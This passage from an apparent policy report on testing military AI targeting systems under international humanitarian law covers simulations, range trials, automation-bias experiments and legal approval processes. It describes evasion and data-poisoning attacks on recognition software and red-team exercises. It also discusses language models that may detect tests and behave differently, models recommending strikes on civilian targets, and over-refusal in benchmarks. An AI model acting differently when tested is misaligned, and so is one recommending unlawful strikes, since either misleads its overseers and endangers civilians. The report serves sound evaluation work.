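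| Sensors | Stable weather allows continuous tracking | Cloud and low light reduce accuracy | The weather worsens during the attack |

Seven variables with three values each make 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Testers can reduce this number with combinatorial testing, which looks for faults that appear only when particular conditions occur together. A well-chosen set of 18 combinations includes every pair of conditions, such as heavy civilian traffic with poor sensors. But many faults may depend on three conditions at once, and 18 combinations can include at most two thirds of the 27 ways to combine the values of any three variables. Testers also have to replace any combination whose conditions contradict each other.

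Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest two ways to use a scenario. Users can take an existing system and ask how they could use it lawfully in that situation, or start with the situation and work out what a lawful system would need. In Land-102, the commercial vehicle with the munitions may look exactly like a grocer's lorry, so a better camera might not help. A team could therefore require that the weapon never attack a commercial vehicle unless a person has identified the vehicle using information other than its appearance. If the weapon obeyed this rule in all 299 independent trials, testers could be 95% confident that it would break the rule less than 1% of the time in the conditions they tested.

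Land-102 also raises questions that are harder to turn into trials, such as whether the weapon can verify, immediately before a strike, that the proportionality assessment is still valid. Testers can check whether the weapon detects a bus driving onto the bridge and suspends the attack, but they cannot score whether the harm to the passengers would be excessive.

The compendium is most useful early on, when lawyers, commanders and engineers are deciding what to test. Discussing all 43 scenarios will improve a team's requirements, but it will not produce error rates, because the scenarios do not indicate how often such situations occur.

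### Simulation, range trials and field data

Testers can run their scenarios on a computer, on a closed range or in real operations. States have argued about how realistic simulations must be, but each of these settings leaves something out:

| Setting | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Rare or dangerous events, repeated as often as necessary | Anything the modellers did not think to include |
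| Range trials | Real sensors, and vehicles whose loads the testers know | The variety of real traffic and the behaviour of ordinary drivers |
| Field data | Real traffic, weather and equipment | Rare events, and the truth about what each vehicle was doing |

The Department of Defense describes simulations that run faster than real time and examine a system's behaviour over trillions of scenarios. But the number of runs can overstate how much has been tested. Suppose a simulator sends a million civilian vehicles past the cameras, but its designers made them all from 40 digital vehicles by varying colour and speed. A perfect score would be much stronger evidence about those 40 designs than about real traffic. If the designers left out mud, the runs would not show how the system responds to a van covered in it.

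Testers can check a simulator by recreating some range trials in it. If the software makes 12 mistakes on 500 vehicles at the range but only 2 on their digital copies, the simulation is too easy. The armed force could still use the simulator to look for failures, because a mistake in an easy simulation probably indicates a real weakness. It should not use the simulator to estimate the false alarm rate.

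On a range, testers can load a lorry with dummy shells, so they know the correct answer. They can also stage an attack that would be too dangerous near civilians. But a range may have only 30 vehicles, and its drivers know they are in a test. They may keep an even distance and stay in lane, whereas a farmer might stop in the road to talk to a neighbour.

Field data come from the right traffic, but the armed force can't stop vehicles in enemy territory to inspect them, so analysts have to label them from other intelligence. If the analysts wrongly label 3 of 3,000 civilian vehicles as military, they could hide three false alarms, more than enough to fail the software. Two analysts can label a sample independently to show how often they disagree, but they may still make the same mistakes.

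The armed force can collect field data safely by running the software without showing its nominations to the operator. This would not work for every system, because a weapon whose attacks change the enemy's behaviour will meet different conditions from one that only watches.

According to the Department of Defense, no single method provides enough evidence, so testers have to combine several. For the cameras, they might use simulation to find conditions in which the software fails, range trials to confirm those failures with real vehicles, and field data to estimate how often the software makes mistakes on the road.

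### Changed conditions

Military software can lose much of its accuracy when conditions change, as Project Maven did in snow and the US Air Force's missile recogniser did with an unfamiliar sensor and angle. An armed force therefore needs to measure the effect of each change instead of assuming that good average accuracy will hold in all conditions.

The most efficient way to do this is to test the same vehicles in both conditions. Suppose testers film 100 military vehicles in dry weather and again in rain:

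| | Detected in rain | Missed in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in dry weather | 55 | 30 |
| Missed in dry weather | 5 | 10 |

The detection rate falls from 85% to 60%. If rain made no difference, the 35 vehicles with different results should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 30 to 5 would occur by chance only about once in 45,000 tests. If the testers had filmed different vehicles in each condition, they could not have ruled out that the second group was harder to recognise.

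Changes to the equipment can matter as much as the weather. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting an AI model to run on different hardware. A company might test the camera software on a powerful computer, then shrink it to run on a drone's smaller one. The smaller version needs its own trials because the original results may not apply to it.

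### Deliberate deception

A result from 3,000 random civilian vehicles applies only to traffic that resembles that sample, and an opponent can search for a disguise that fools the software. Suppose a pattern of tape on a bus's roof makes the software classify the bus as a troop carrier, and none of the 3,000 test vehicles had that pattern. If the enemy put it on every bus the week after the test, the error rate for buses could be close to 100%, even though the rate measured in the test was below 0.1%.

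The manual calls for tests of several kinds of attack. Evasion means disguising or altering what the sensors detect. Data poisoning means corrupting the data that developers use to train or test the model. To test the cameras against evasion, testers need to make troop carriers look like buses and buses look like troop carriers.

Random sampling is not enough, so the armed force could also give a team of experts two weeks to attack the software, using a copy of it and materials that the enemy could obtain. The software might fail the test if the team finds a disguise that causes a wrong nomination in more than 1 of 20 trials. But a poor team could make weak software look secure. The armed force can check the team by also giving it a version with a known weakness. If the team does not find that weakness, its failure to break the real version is weak evidence that the software is secure. Even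 a good team can show only that the software withstood the attacks the team tried with the time and information it had.

### US test guidance

The realistic testing that US policy requires for autonomous weapons includes analysis of unexpected behaviour, and testers must test again after changes to the software. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual adds detailed rules for operational testing, which examines whether a system works in the hands of its users. It separates the data into four groups:

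| Data | Use | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Teach the model | Developers and testers |
| Validation data | Tune the model and assess its learning | Developers and testers |
| Test data | Assess the finished model | Developers and testers |
| Independent test data | Assess performance in operational conditions | Testers, but not developers |

The independent data must contain no examples from the other groups and must include conditions that differ from those in the training data, so that testers can see how the model handles change. Keeping the data secret prevents developers from adjusting the software until it passes that test. Secrecy becomes less effective if testers report every error and the developers fix them one by one, so later versions must be tested on new vehicles.

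The manual also calls for testers to measure how similar the test data are to the training data and to the environment where the system will operate. Test pictures that are very similar to the training data make the test too easy, and pictures of a desert would reveal little about how the system would perform on a road through farmland.

The manual's main criteria are whether a system is effective, suitable for its users, able to survive attack and, where relevant, lethal. Testers must also consider five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Compliance with IHL is not one of these criteria, and the manual sets no acceptable false alarm rate for civilian vehicles. US policy requires a separate legal review, so lawyers should ask for the measurements they need before the trials begin. Otherwise, the final report may include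 a detection rate for tanks but no data on ambulances.

The 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems refers to law mainly through a political declaration that 58 countries had endorsed. Under the declaration, military uses of AI must comply with international law, and states should test these systems for well-defined uses throughout their life cycles. The guidebook concludes that testers need to examine the most dangerous uses as well as the most common ones. This supports testing the dusty ambulance scenario even if such an ambulance passes only once a month, but the guidebook does not specify how many errors would be acceptable.

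Both documents leave out systems that matter for targeting. The guidebook excludes decision aids that take no physical action, so it would not apply to the cameras unless the armed force connected them to an armed drone. The manual excludes generative AI until methods for testing it mature. Neither therefore covers a language model that reads intelligence reports and recommends targets, although the Department has a separate *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

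## Testing decision support: language models and the people who use them

The effect of a decision-support system depends on what people do with its advice. The camera software could nominate a school bus as a target and harm nobody if the operator notices the children on board. It could also correctly nominate a troop carrier and still contribute to an unlawful attack if the operator approves the strike without checking the house beside the road. The law applies to the decision to attack, so testing only the software's outputs is not enough.

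Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, want testers to evaluate the model together with its data and interface, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work. They warn that a model with an acceptable benchmark score may behave very differently in a targeting process where people have seconds to judge each of thousands of outputs.

### Comparing people, software and both together

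Testers need three sets of results for the same vehicles. One group of operators picks targets from the video without any software. The software then picks targets by itself, and testers count every nomination as if someone had approved it. Finally, a different group of operators reviews the software's nominations, because the first group might remember the vehicles.

Over 100 days on the invented road, the results for the cautious version of the software might look like this:

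| Who picks the targets | Military vehicles picked, out of 2,000 | Civilian vehicles picked, out of 98,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 1,200 | 980 |
| Software alone | 1,600 | 98 |
| Operators reviewing the software's nominations | 1,440 | 49 |

Here the operators make far fewer mistakes with the software than without it. They also improve on its results by rejecting half of its wrong nominations, although they reject a tenth of the correct ones too. If they had approved every nomination, the last two rows would be identical, and the armed force could not claim that human review protected anyone.

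The operators cannot find the 400 military vehicles that the software missed, because they see only its nominations. Misses are more dangerous if the software also warns of hospitals and schools, because an operator who gets no warning may assume that there are none.

### Planting wrong recommendations

The cautious version makes only about one wrong nomination a day, so testers would wait months to see how operators handle its mistakes. Testers can instead plant wrong nominations in an exercise and count how many the operators catch. They also have to count the correct nominations that operators reject, because an operator could catch every mistake by rejecting every nomination.

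The exercise should have a realistic error rate, because if half the nominations are wrong, operators will become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work. For the cautious version, a realistic rate is about one wrong nomination in 17. Suppose the armed force requires operators to catch at least 90% of wrong nominations. Testers could give 29 operators 17 nominations each, one of them wrong. If all 29 operators catch the wrong one, the testers can be 95% confident that the requirement is met. They should add some sessions with either zero or two wrong nominations, so that operators don't stop looking once they have found one.

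The planted mistakes should resemble the software's real ones. If the software usually confuses olive-green tankers with army lorries, testers learn little from whether an operator catches a mislabelled red tractor. Some mistakes may be impossible to see on video, such as labelling a requisitioned lorry as military when the army returned it to its owner yesterday. For these mistakes, testers can check whether the operator asks for more information before approving the strike.

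Testers then repeat the exercise with less time and more work. Suppose operators catch 92% of the mistakes with five minutes per nomination, 75% with one minute and 40% with 20 seconds. To meet the 90% requirement, the armed force would have to allow about five minutes per nomination, which limits each operator to 96 nominations in an eight-hour shift. One operator could handle the 68 nominations a day that the eager version makes for one road, but ten roads would need eight operators. If the commander supplied only two, the test result would no longer apply.

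Time per decision and total workload need separate tests. An operator who does well with 20 seconds for each of ten nominations may do badly after six hours at the same pace. Testers can look for this by planting similar mistakes in the first and last hours of a shift.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence missiles killed three people. The automated system made an identification error, and established practice favoured its automatic settings.

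People can also trust a system too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that information under extreme stress.

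Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

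Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was an estimated 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much.

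These percentages include people who were right to change their answers, so they are not rates of automation bias. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, hardly better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

The newer study by Kahn and colleagues looks directly at wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets did the same task, and the researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores and AI background. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. A favourable test report may therefore make operators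 less critical of the software.

The study suggests, but does not prove, that military training helps. The cadets volunteered, came from one academy and took the survey three years after the civilians, and AI tools became much more common in between. They were also not yet officers and were not choosing real targets.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this count probably includes trials in which people's first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change. Otherwise, since only about half the trials had correct advice, people would have ignored it nine times out of ten. A test of the camera operators should record agreement separately from rejection.

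Both experiments may underestimate automation bias in real targeting. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the camera operator sees a vehicle only because the software has nominated it. The advice was also wrong about half the time. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. Operators of the cautious version, who see 16 correct nominations for every wrong one, could be worse at catching mistakes than operators of the eager version, so the armed force has to test each version with its own operators.

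### Reported reviews in Gaza and Iran

There is little public evidence about how long people spend reviewing real targets nominated by AI. Shoker and Dorsey repeat reports that some Israeli soldiers in Gaza had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and say that the use of the AI system Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

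The two accounts partly concern different things. Records could settle how long officers looked at each name, but the acceptable confidence level is a policy, and a commander who accepts many errors may see little reason for a long review. Even if records confirmed a time of 20 seconds, that could be the whole review or only the last of several checks. The size of the list would make a short review tempting. One officer could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days at 20 seconds each, whereas ten officers would need about 230 days at 30 minutes each.

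The pace of the strikes in the war against Iran that began in February 2026 is better documented than the reviews. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites The Washington Post's figure of 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 13,000 after one month, while Shoker and Dorsey give more than 13,000 in 38 days. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven.

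A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but estimating how long each review took requires knowing how many people did the work and when. With 100 officers on duty at all times, each target could have received 2.4 hours of one officer's attention, compared with less than three minutes if only two were on duty. Planners may also have checked many of the targets before the war.

Maven appears to greatly reduce the number of people needed for targeting. According to an earlier figure reported by Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems used in Iran had largely worked as programmed but that the people using them might be unable to keep up.

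Neither Shoker and Dorsey nor Kahn and colleagues report the share of nominations that reviewers rejected. That figure would be useful even without review times. Suppose a system makes 100 nominations and ten are wrong. If reviewers approve 98, at least eight of the wrong ones get through. If they approve 90, the ten they rejected could be all of the wrong ones or none of them, and someone would have to examine the rejected cases to find out.

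The US defence department says that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% during an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the figure and that saving time does not make the information more accurate. The department could answer the second objection by planting false information in the next exercise and comparing how much of it people catch with and without the assistant.

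Casualty figures cannot replace such tests. The monitoring group Airwars counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran during the first 40 days, but that total does not show how many involved a bad recommendation. In *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after AI was introduced, but this does not prove that AI was the cause, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

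### Benchmarks for language models

Shoker and Dorsey report that US forces also used large language models in Iran to identify and prioritise targets. Such models can summarise intelligence and propose whole plans, so their mistakes can go far beyond mislabelling a vehicle. Researchers have begun testing them on IHL in increasingly realistic ways.

The simplest test is to ask a model for something illegal. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models 322 requests for help with violations, based on 161 rules that the ICRC considers customary law. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o refused more than 98%. Mavi and colleagues also checked whether the models explained their refusals. A standard safety instruction improved most models' explanations,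 but requests that used technical language or asked for computer code exposed weaknesses.

A model that refused every request would score 100% on such a test but be useless to a commander who wanted to obey the law. For example, it would not help an officer work out which of two bombs endangers fewer civilians. Testers should therefore include lawful requests and count how many the model refuses.

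*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) looked at what models choose when nobody asks them to break the law. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on five military, five civilian and five "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations.

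| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | About one in six | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | About one in three | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | About two in three | 3.47 |

A simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so strikes on civilian targets were rare even for Llama 3.1. But a staff officer who used such a model every day would eventually receive an unlawful suggestion. The models also became more dangerous as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty value based on past attacks, such as 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, a change that a single-question test would miss.

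Drinkall warns that the set-up probably influenced the results, because half the available actions were strikes. He also had no human players for comparison, so the study cannot show whether officers would have chosen better.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for scoring the models' plans. Three language models then used the checklists to decide, by majority vote, whether each plan stayed within the legal limits in the scenario.

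| Model | Legal limits respected | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The last three are small models that can run on a laptop in the field. Compressing them to save memory made them worse, and the most compressed version of Llama-3.2-3B respected only 7.5% of the limits. Models usually broke a rule because they failed to identify that it applied. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals have special protection.

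Li and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to refuse is unrelated to its compliance. Their figures only partly support this, because the small models refused least and also complied least. Among the three best models, however, the one that complied most refused least. All three refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. This suggests that the sensitivity of the topic, rather than the law, triggered the refusals.

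*ARMOR 2025* (2026) covers more models, testing 21 commercial ones with 519 prompts based on military doctrine. It measures accuracy and refusals, and reports "critical gaps in safety alignment".

### Whose interpretation the answer key contains

Writing a benchmark's answer key requires interpreting the law. Mavi and colleagues use the 161 rules in the ICRC's statement of customary law, but states do not accept all of the ICRC's readings. Suppose a model has to advise an officer on a vehicle that is 60% likely to be military. Under the ICRC's strict approach to doubt, the model should tell the officer to seek more information, but under Norway's standard an attack may be permissible. A benchmark could therefore mark the same answer right or wrong, depending on which standard its key follows.

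Drinkall used fixed labels, so a strike on a commercial airport always counted as an attack on a civilian target. In a real war, the airport could become a military objective if troops were flying from it. He presents his figures only as signs of what a model tends to recommend.

The checklists in *WARBENCH* contain more legal detail, but they also cover proportionality, on which military and academic experts often disagree. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations that Li and colleagues counted, more than any other kind. A different panel of lawyers might have passed some of the plans judged disproportionate. The three models that applied the checklists, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the nine tested, so they may have overlooked the same legal limits in other models' plans as in their own.

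An answer key based on doctrine reflects the views of the armed force that wrote the doctrine. This may suit that force, but an ally with a different doctrine could not rely on the score. A buyer should have its own lawyers answer a sample of the questions before they see the key. If they disagree with the key on 15 questions out of 100, a three-point difference between two models is very weak evidence of which one would give that buyer better legal advice.

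### Behaviour in tests and in use

Benchmark questions describe neater situations than those in military work, remove real names and often make the legal problem obvious. A model may recognise such a question as a test and respond more cautiously than it would to a routine request. It could also take more risks if it treats the scenario as a game in which nobody can get hurt. A benchmark score does not show which of these happened.

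Li and colleagues checked whether models had memorised their scenarios and discarded any that showed signs of it. This was sensible, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested even if it has not seen the scenarios before. *The Law-Following AI Framework* also warns that good refusal rates may not last when users try to get round them, when conversations are long or when the model can act more independently.

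Testers can compare a model's performance on short questions and realistic tasks by presenting the same case in both forms. The short question asks about a convoy near a hospital. The longer task requires the model to produce the morning's target list from 40 pages of ordinary message traffic, in which one line mentions the hospital. If the model respects the hospital's protection in 92 of 100 short questions but only 70 of 100 longer tasks, the armed force should not rely on the first figure. The model may have recognised the short questions as tests, or it may have missed the line about the hospital in the longer tasks. Testers could separate these explanations by labelling half of the longer tasks as an exercise and seeing whether the label changes the results.

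The model's users also need to take part in the longer version. A language model can support a wrong nomination with a fluent explanation. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Testers could show half the operators a nomination with its explanation and the other half the nomination alone, then compare how many mistakes each group catches.

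Testers should plant omissions in the model's summaries as well as false statements. Suppose a report mentions that a family has moved into a farmhouse, but the summary leaves this out. An operator who reads only the summary cannot notice the omission, so testers should record how many operators open the original report and find the mention of the family.

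## Approving the system and reviewing it again

Testing measures the error rates of the camera software and of the operators who use it. An official must then decide whether the armed force may use the system and under what limits, and reconsider that decision when something changes.

### From the rule to the condition of use

Suppose the company submits an improved version of the cautious software, and testers try it in daylight and dry weather. The reviewer could summarise the evidence like this:

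| Rule | Interpretation | Requirement | Test result | Remaining doubt | Condition of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | A few wrong nominations are tolerable because an operator checks each one | False alarm rate below 0.1% | 2 false alarms on 6,300 civilian vehicles | No trials in rain or at night | Daylight and dry weather only |
| Doubt about status | The operator must resolve doubt before a strike | Operators catch at least 90% of wrong nominations | 29 operators each caught the one planted mistake | Operators may miss more when rushed | At least five minutes per nomination |
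| Special protection | Any vehicle with a visible red cross is protected | Software nominates fewer than 1% of such vehicles | None nominated in 299 trials | Mud may hide the cross | Operator rejects vehicles with unreadable markings |
| Proportionality | Only a person can judge whether harm is excessive | The commander decides before each strike | No test exists | The commander may judge wrongly | Colonel Marsh decides and records her reasons |

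In the first three rows, the condition addresses the remaining doubt. The reviewer should send back any row where it does not, for example if the conditions allow use in rain but nobody has tested the software in it.

Naming Colonel Marsh prevents the operator, the lawyer and the commander from each assuming that someone else made the decision. The record should also name a deputy for when she is asleep or on leave.

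### Assurance cases

An assurance case explains why the results in the table are sufficient. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true in stated conditions. For the cameras, the main claim might be that operators using version 4 on this road, in daylight and dry weather, can verify targets as IHL requires. Engineers divide this into smaller claims, such as that the software rarely nominates civilian vehicles and that operators notice when it does. They keep dividing until they can support each claim with a trial, an inspection or a proof.

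*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes assurance cases for the US defence department. Each case would set out explicit claims and the evidence for them, from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity reports. Developers would maintain the case after the system enters service.

A reviewer should look first for missing claims. The case may cover the software and the operators but not whether the weapon hits the vehicle that the operator approved. If the video arrives 40 seconds late, a lorry travelling at 50 km/h has already moved about 550 metres, and a school bus may be in the place where the operator's screen shows the lorry.

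Some of the evidence may come from conditions unlike those where the system will be used. Suppose the company filmed 4,000 of the 6,300 civilian vehicles on a motorway in its own country, and both false alarms were among the other 2,300. Those 2,300 vehicles give an upper limit of about 0.27% on the false alarm rate, nearly three times the permitted rate.

The reviewer should also compare the date of each threshold with the date of the trials. Suppose the March plan required a false alarm rate below 0.05%, the April trials failed to meet that limit, and the May plan raised it to 0.1%. There may be a good reason for the change, but whoever made it knew which limit the software could meet. The official responsible should justify the new limit on legal grounds and order another trial with new vehicles.

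Two careful reviewers may still reach different conclusions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) identifies the lack of objective criteria for accepting an assurance case as a problem. An armed force can have two reviewers assess the same case separately. If only one of them objects to the motorway footage, the approving official at least learns that the reviewers disagree about it.

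### Approval under JSP 936

The British Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), sets out who may approve military AI. It covers decision-support software and object recognition for surveillance, so it would apply to the cameras even if Article 36 did not.

Project teams rate each use by the likelihood and impact of its ethical risks. The most serious cases go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The armed services and other main branches of the ministry can approve the least serious ones themselves. Each branch must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and submit a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

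The rating depends on the risk that would remain if all the safeguards worked as intended. If the team assumes that operators will always take five minutes over a nomination, the risk looks small and the decision may never reach a senior official who would question that assumption. Teams should therefore have to test a safeguard before using it to lower the rating.

In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) criticise the directive's treatment of law. The directive's section on legal and ethical questions has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, and its passages on assurance do not mention law. The directive requires teams to take legal advice at the start of a project and at relevant later stages, but the yearly statement covers ethics, so it cannot replace a legal review.

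Some systems may never receive a legal review. Sari and Evans conclude that a hypothetical system that recommends strikes to a commander is neither a means nor a method of attack, though Article 36 would probably cover it under Buchan's broader reading. In its cover note, the ministry describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

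### How conditions reach commanders

Under JSP 936, teams must define the circumstances in which a system may operate and explain them to its operators. Limits on these circumstances can concern place, time or function. Buchan cites a 2023 expert meeting where participants wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions the reviewer had considered. The users and advisers could then tell whether a new use required another review or only legal advice on the operation.

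For the cameras, the instructions might fit on one page:

| Limit | Instruction | Technical control |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Use only on the road between the bridge and the quarry | Software rejects video from other cameras |
| Duration | Use from sunrise to sunset; approval expires after 90 days | Software stops at sunset and on the expiry date |
| Target type | Nominate only tanks, armoured carriers and marked army lorries | Software hides all other vehicle types |
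| Supervision | A trained operator spends at least five minutes on each nomination | "Approve" button stays locked for five minutes |

Technical controls are harder to ignore than written instructions, but they may enforce only part of a condition. For example, locking a button for five minutes makes the operator wait, but the operator may look at something else during that time.

Suppose the software has no such lock, and a commander uses the cameras after sunset because he hears that enemy convoys now travel at night. The daylight tests no longer show that the nominations are reliable, but this does not automatically violate IHL. If a patrol identifies each vehicle independently, the commander may still have good grounds for an attack.

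Sari and Evans say that a commander who attacks on a system's recommendation, without reassurance that the system meets legal standards, is doing something like flipping a coin. The commander would fail to meet the duty to verify the target, and the attack might also be indiscriminate. In certain circumstances, the commander could be criminally responsible. Sari and Evans accept that commanders may rely on experts instead of testing systems personally.

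If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, JSP 936 requires the armed force to take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. An armed force could do the same when people break the conditions of use, and find out why they broke them. If commanders on several roads are using the cameras at night, they probably have a real military need to, and the armed force should consider running night trials.

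### Changes that reopen the review

Buchan would require a new review after a "material" change, and the 2026 draft elements after a "substantial" one. In a 2016 statement that Buchan quotes, the British defence ministry went further and promised another review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. An armed force can avoid arguing over each update by agreeing on a list beforehand:

| Change | Response |
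|---|---|
| Security patch that leaves every output on stored test videos the same | Record the patch |
| New screen layout for operators | Repeat the exercise with planted mistakes |
| Retraining with new pictures | Repeat the recognition tests; a lawyer examines any new kinds of error |
| Use on a road through a town | Review again, because the traffic and the danger to civilians are different |
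| Sending nominations directly to an armed drone | Conduct a full review as an autonomous weapon |

JSP 936 requires regression tests after retraining, to check that the update has not damaged something that used to work. A model can lose an old ability while learning a new one, a fault known as catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the old version nominates 3 of 10,000 civilian vehicles in the stored videos. The new version nominates only 2, but both are ambulances that the old version handled correctly. The total number of mistakes does not reveal this loss, so the pass criteria should include a separate limit for protected vehicles.

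Small changes can also add up. If the approved version has a false alarm rate of 0.03% and each of ten updates adds 0.01 percentage points, the rate reaches 0.13%, which is over the 0.1% limit. Testers should therefore compare each update with the approved version as well as the previous one.

### Systems that learn in use

A list of updates is little help in reviewing a system that learns in use. Suppose the camera software learns from operators' decisions, and tired operators mistakenly approve several white vans. The software then nominates more white vans, and the operators approve some of those too. If copies of the software learn separately on ten roads, they gradually become ten different systems, and a test of one copy is weak evidence about the others.

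JSP 936 recommends that teams plan how they will control and assure any learning the system does in service. The safest method is to switch this learning off. The armed force then stores the new data, retrains the software at a base and tests the result like any other update. This takes time, so the system might fail to recognise an enemy's repainted lorries for weeks.

The armed force could instead allow limited learning. For example, the software might adjust to changes in light but not to operators' decisions about which vehicles are military. The software could run the stored tests every night and return to the approved version if it fails. These tests would not catch the problem with white vans if the stored videos contained no white vans. Before approving a system that learns from operators, the reviewer should therefore ask testers to feed it hundreds of wrong decisions and check whether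 it stays within its limits.

### Logs and incident reports

*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the US think tank CSIS, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use because its surroundings or the enemy's behaviour have changed. JSP 936 requires monitoring of the system and its environment, but specifies the rate only as "appropriate". A useful log for the cameras would record the software version, the video, the operator's name, the time spent on each nomination and the decision.

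Incident reports alone can be misleading because operators report only the mistakes they notice. Suppose operators approve 480 nominations in 30 days and report 5 others as wrong. Analysts then recheck a random 48 of the approved ones and find that 4 were civilian vehicles. This suggests that the operators missed about 40 mistakes among the 480.

The software would then have made about 45 wrong nominations among the month's 29,400 civilian vehicles, a rate of 0.15%. The operators would have caught only one in nine, far below the required 90%. Without this estimate, five incident reports might have looked like good performance. The estimate is rough because it is based on four errors, but it is a good reason to suspend the system and investigate.

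### Evidence that suppliers hold

Buyers often depend on suppliers for evidence. JSP 936 requires the ministry to have the same confidence in AI it buys as in AI it develops. Suppliers must demonstrate their competence and explain why any third-party software they use does not undermine confidence in the product. Someone must also document where all the training and test data came from.

The directive is weaker on access. Contracts "should" consider access to data and algorithms, and who owns the tests, but in JSP 936 "should" marks a recommendation and "must" an obligation. A project team could therefore decide not to buy these rights and later find that it cannot repeat the supplier's tests after an update.

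CETaS, a British security research centre, identified opaque supply chains and a lack of robust security testing as risks of using outside companies' AI for national security (2024). Suppliers may also have trade secrets to protect. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* discusses dividing an assurance case into modules and hiding their inner parts. A reviewer might then read that the training data included none of the test vehicles but be unable to check that claim.

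An independent assessor could inspect the hidden parts confidentially, but Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, find that such services are in limited supply and limited demand. The armed force can also test the software on vehicles the supplier has never seen, which requires only a working copy.

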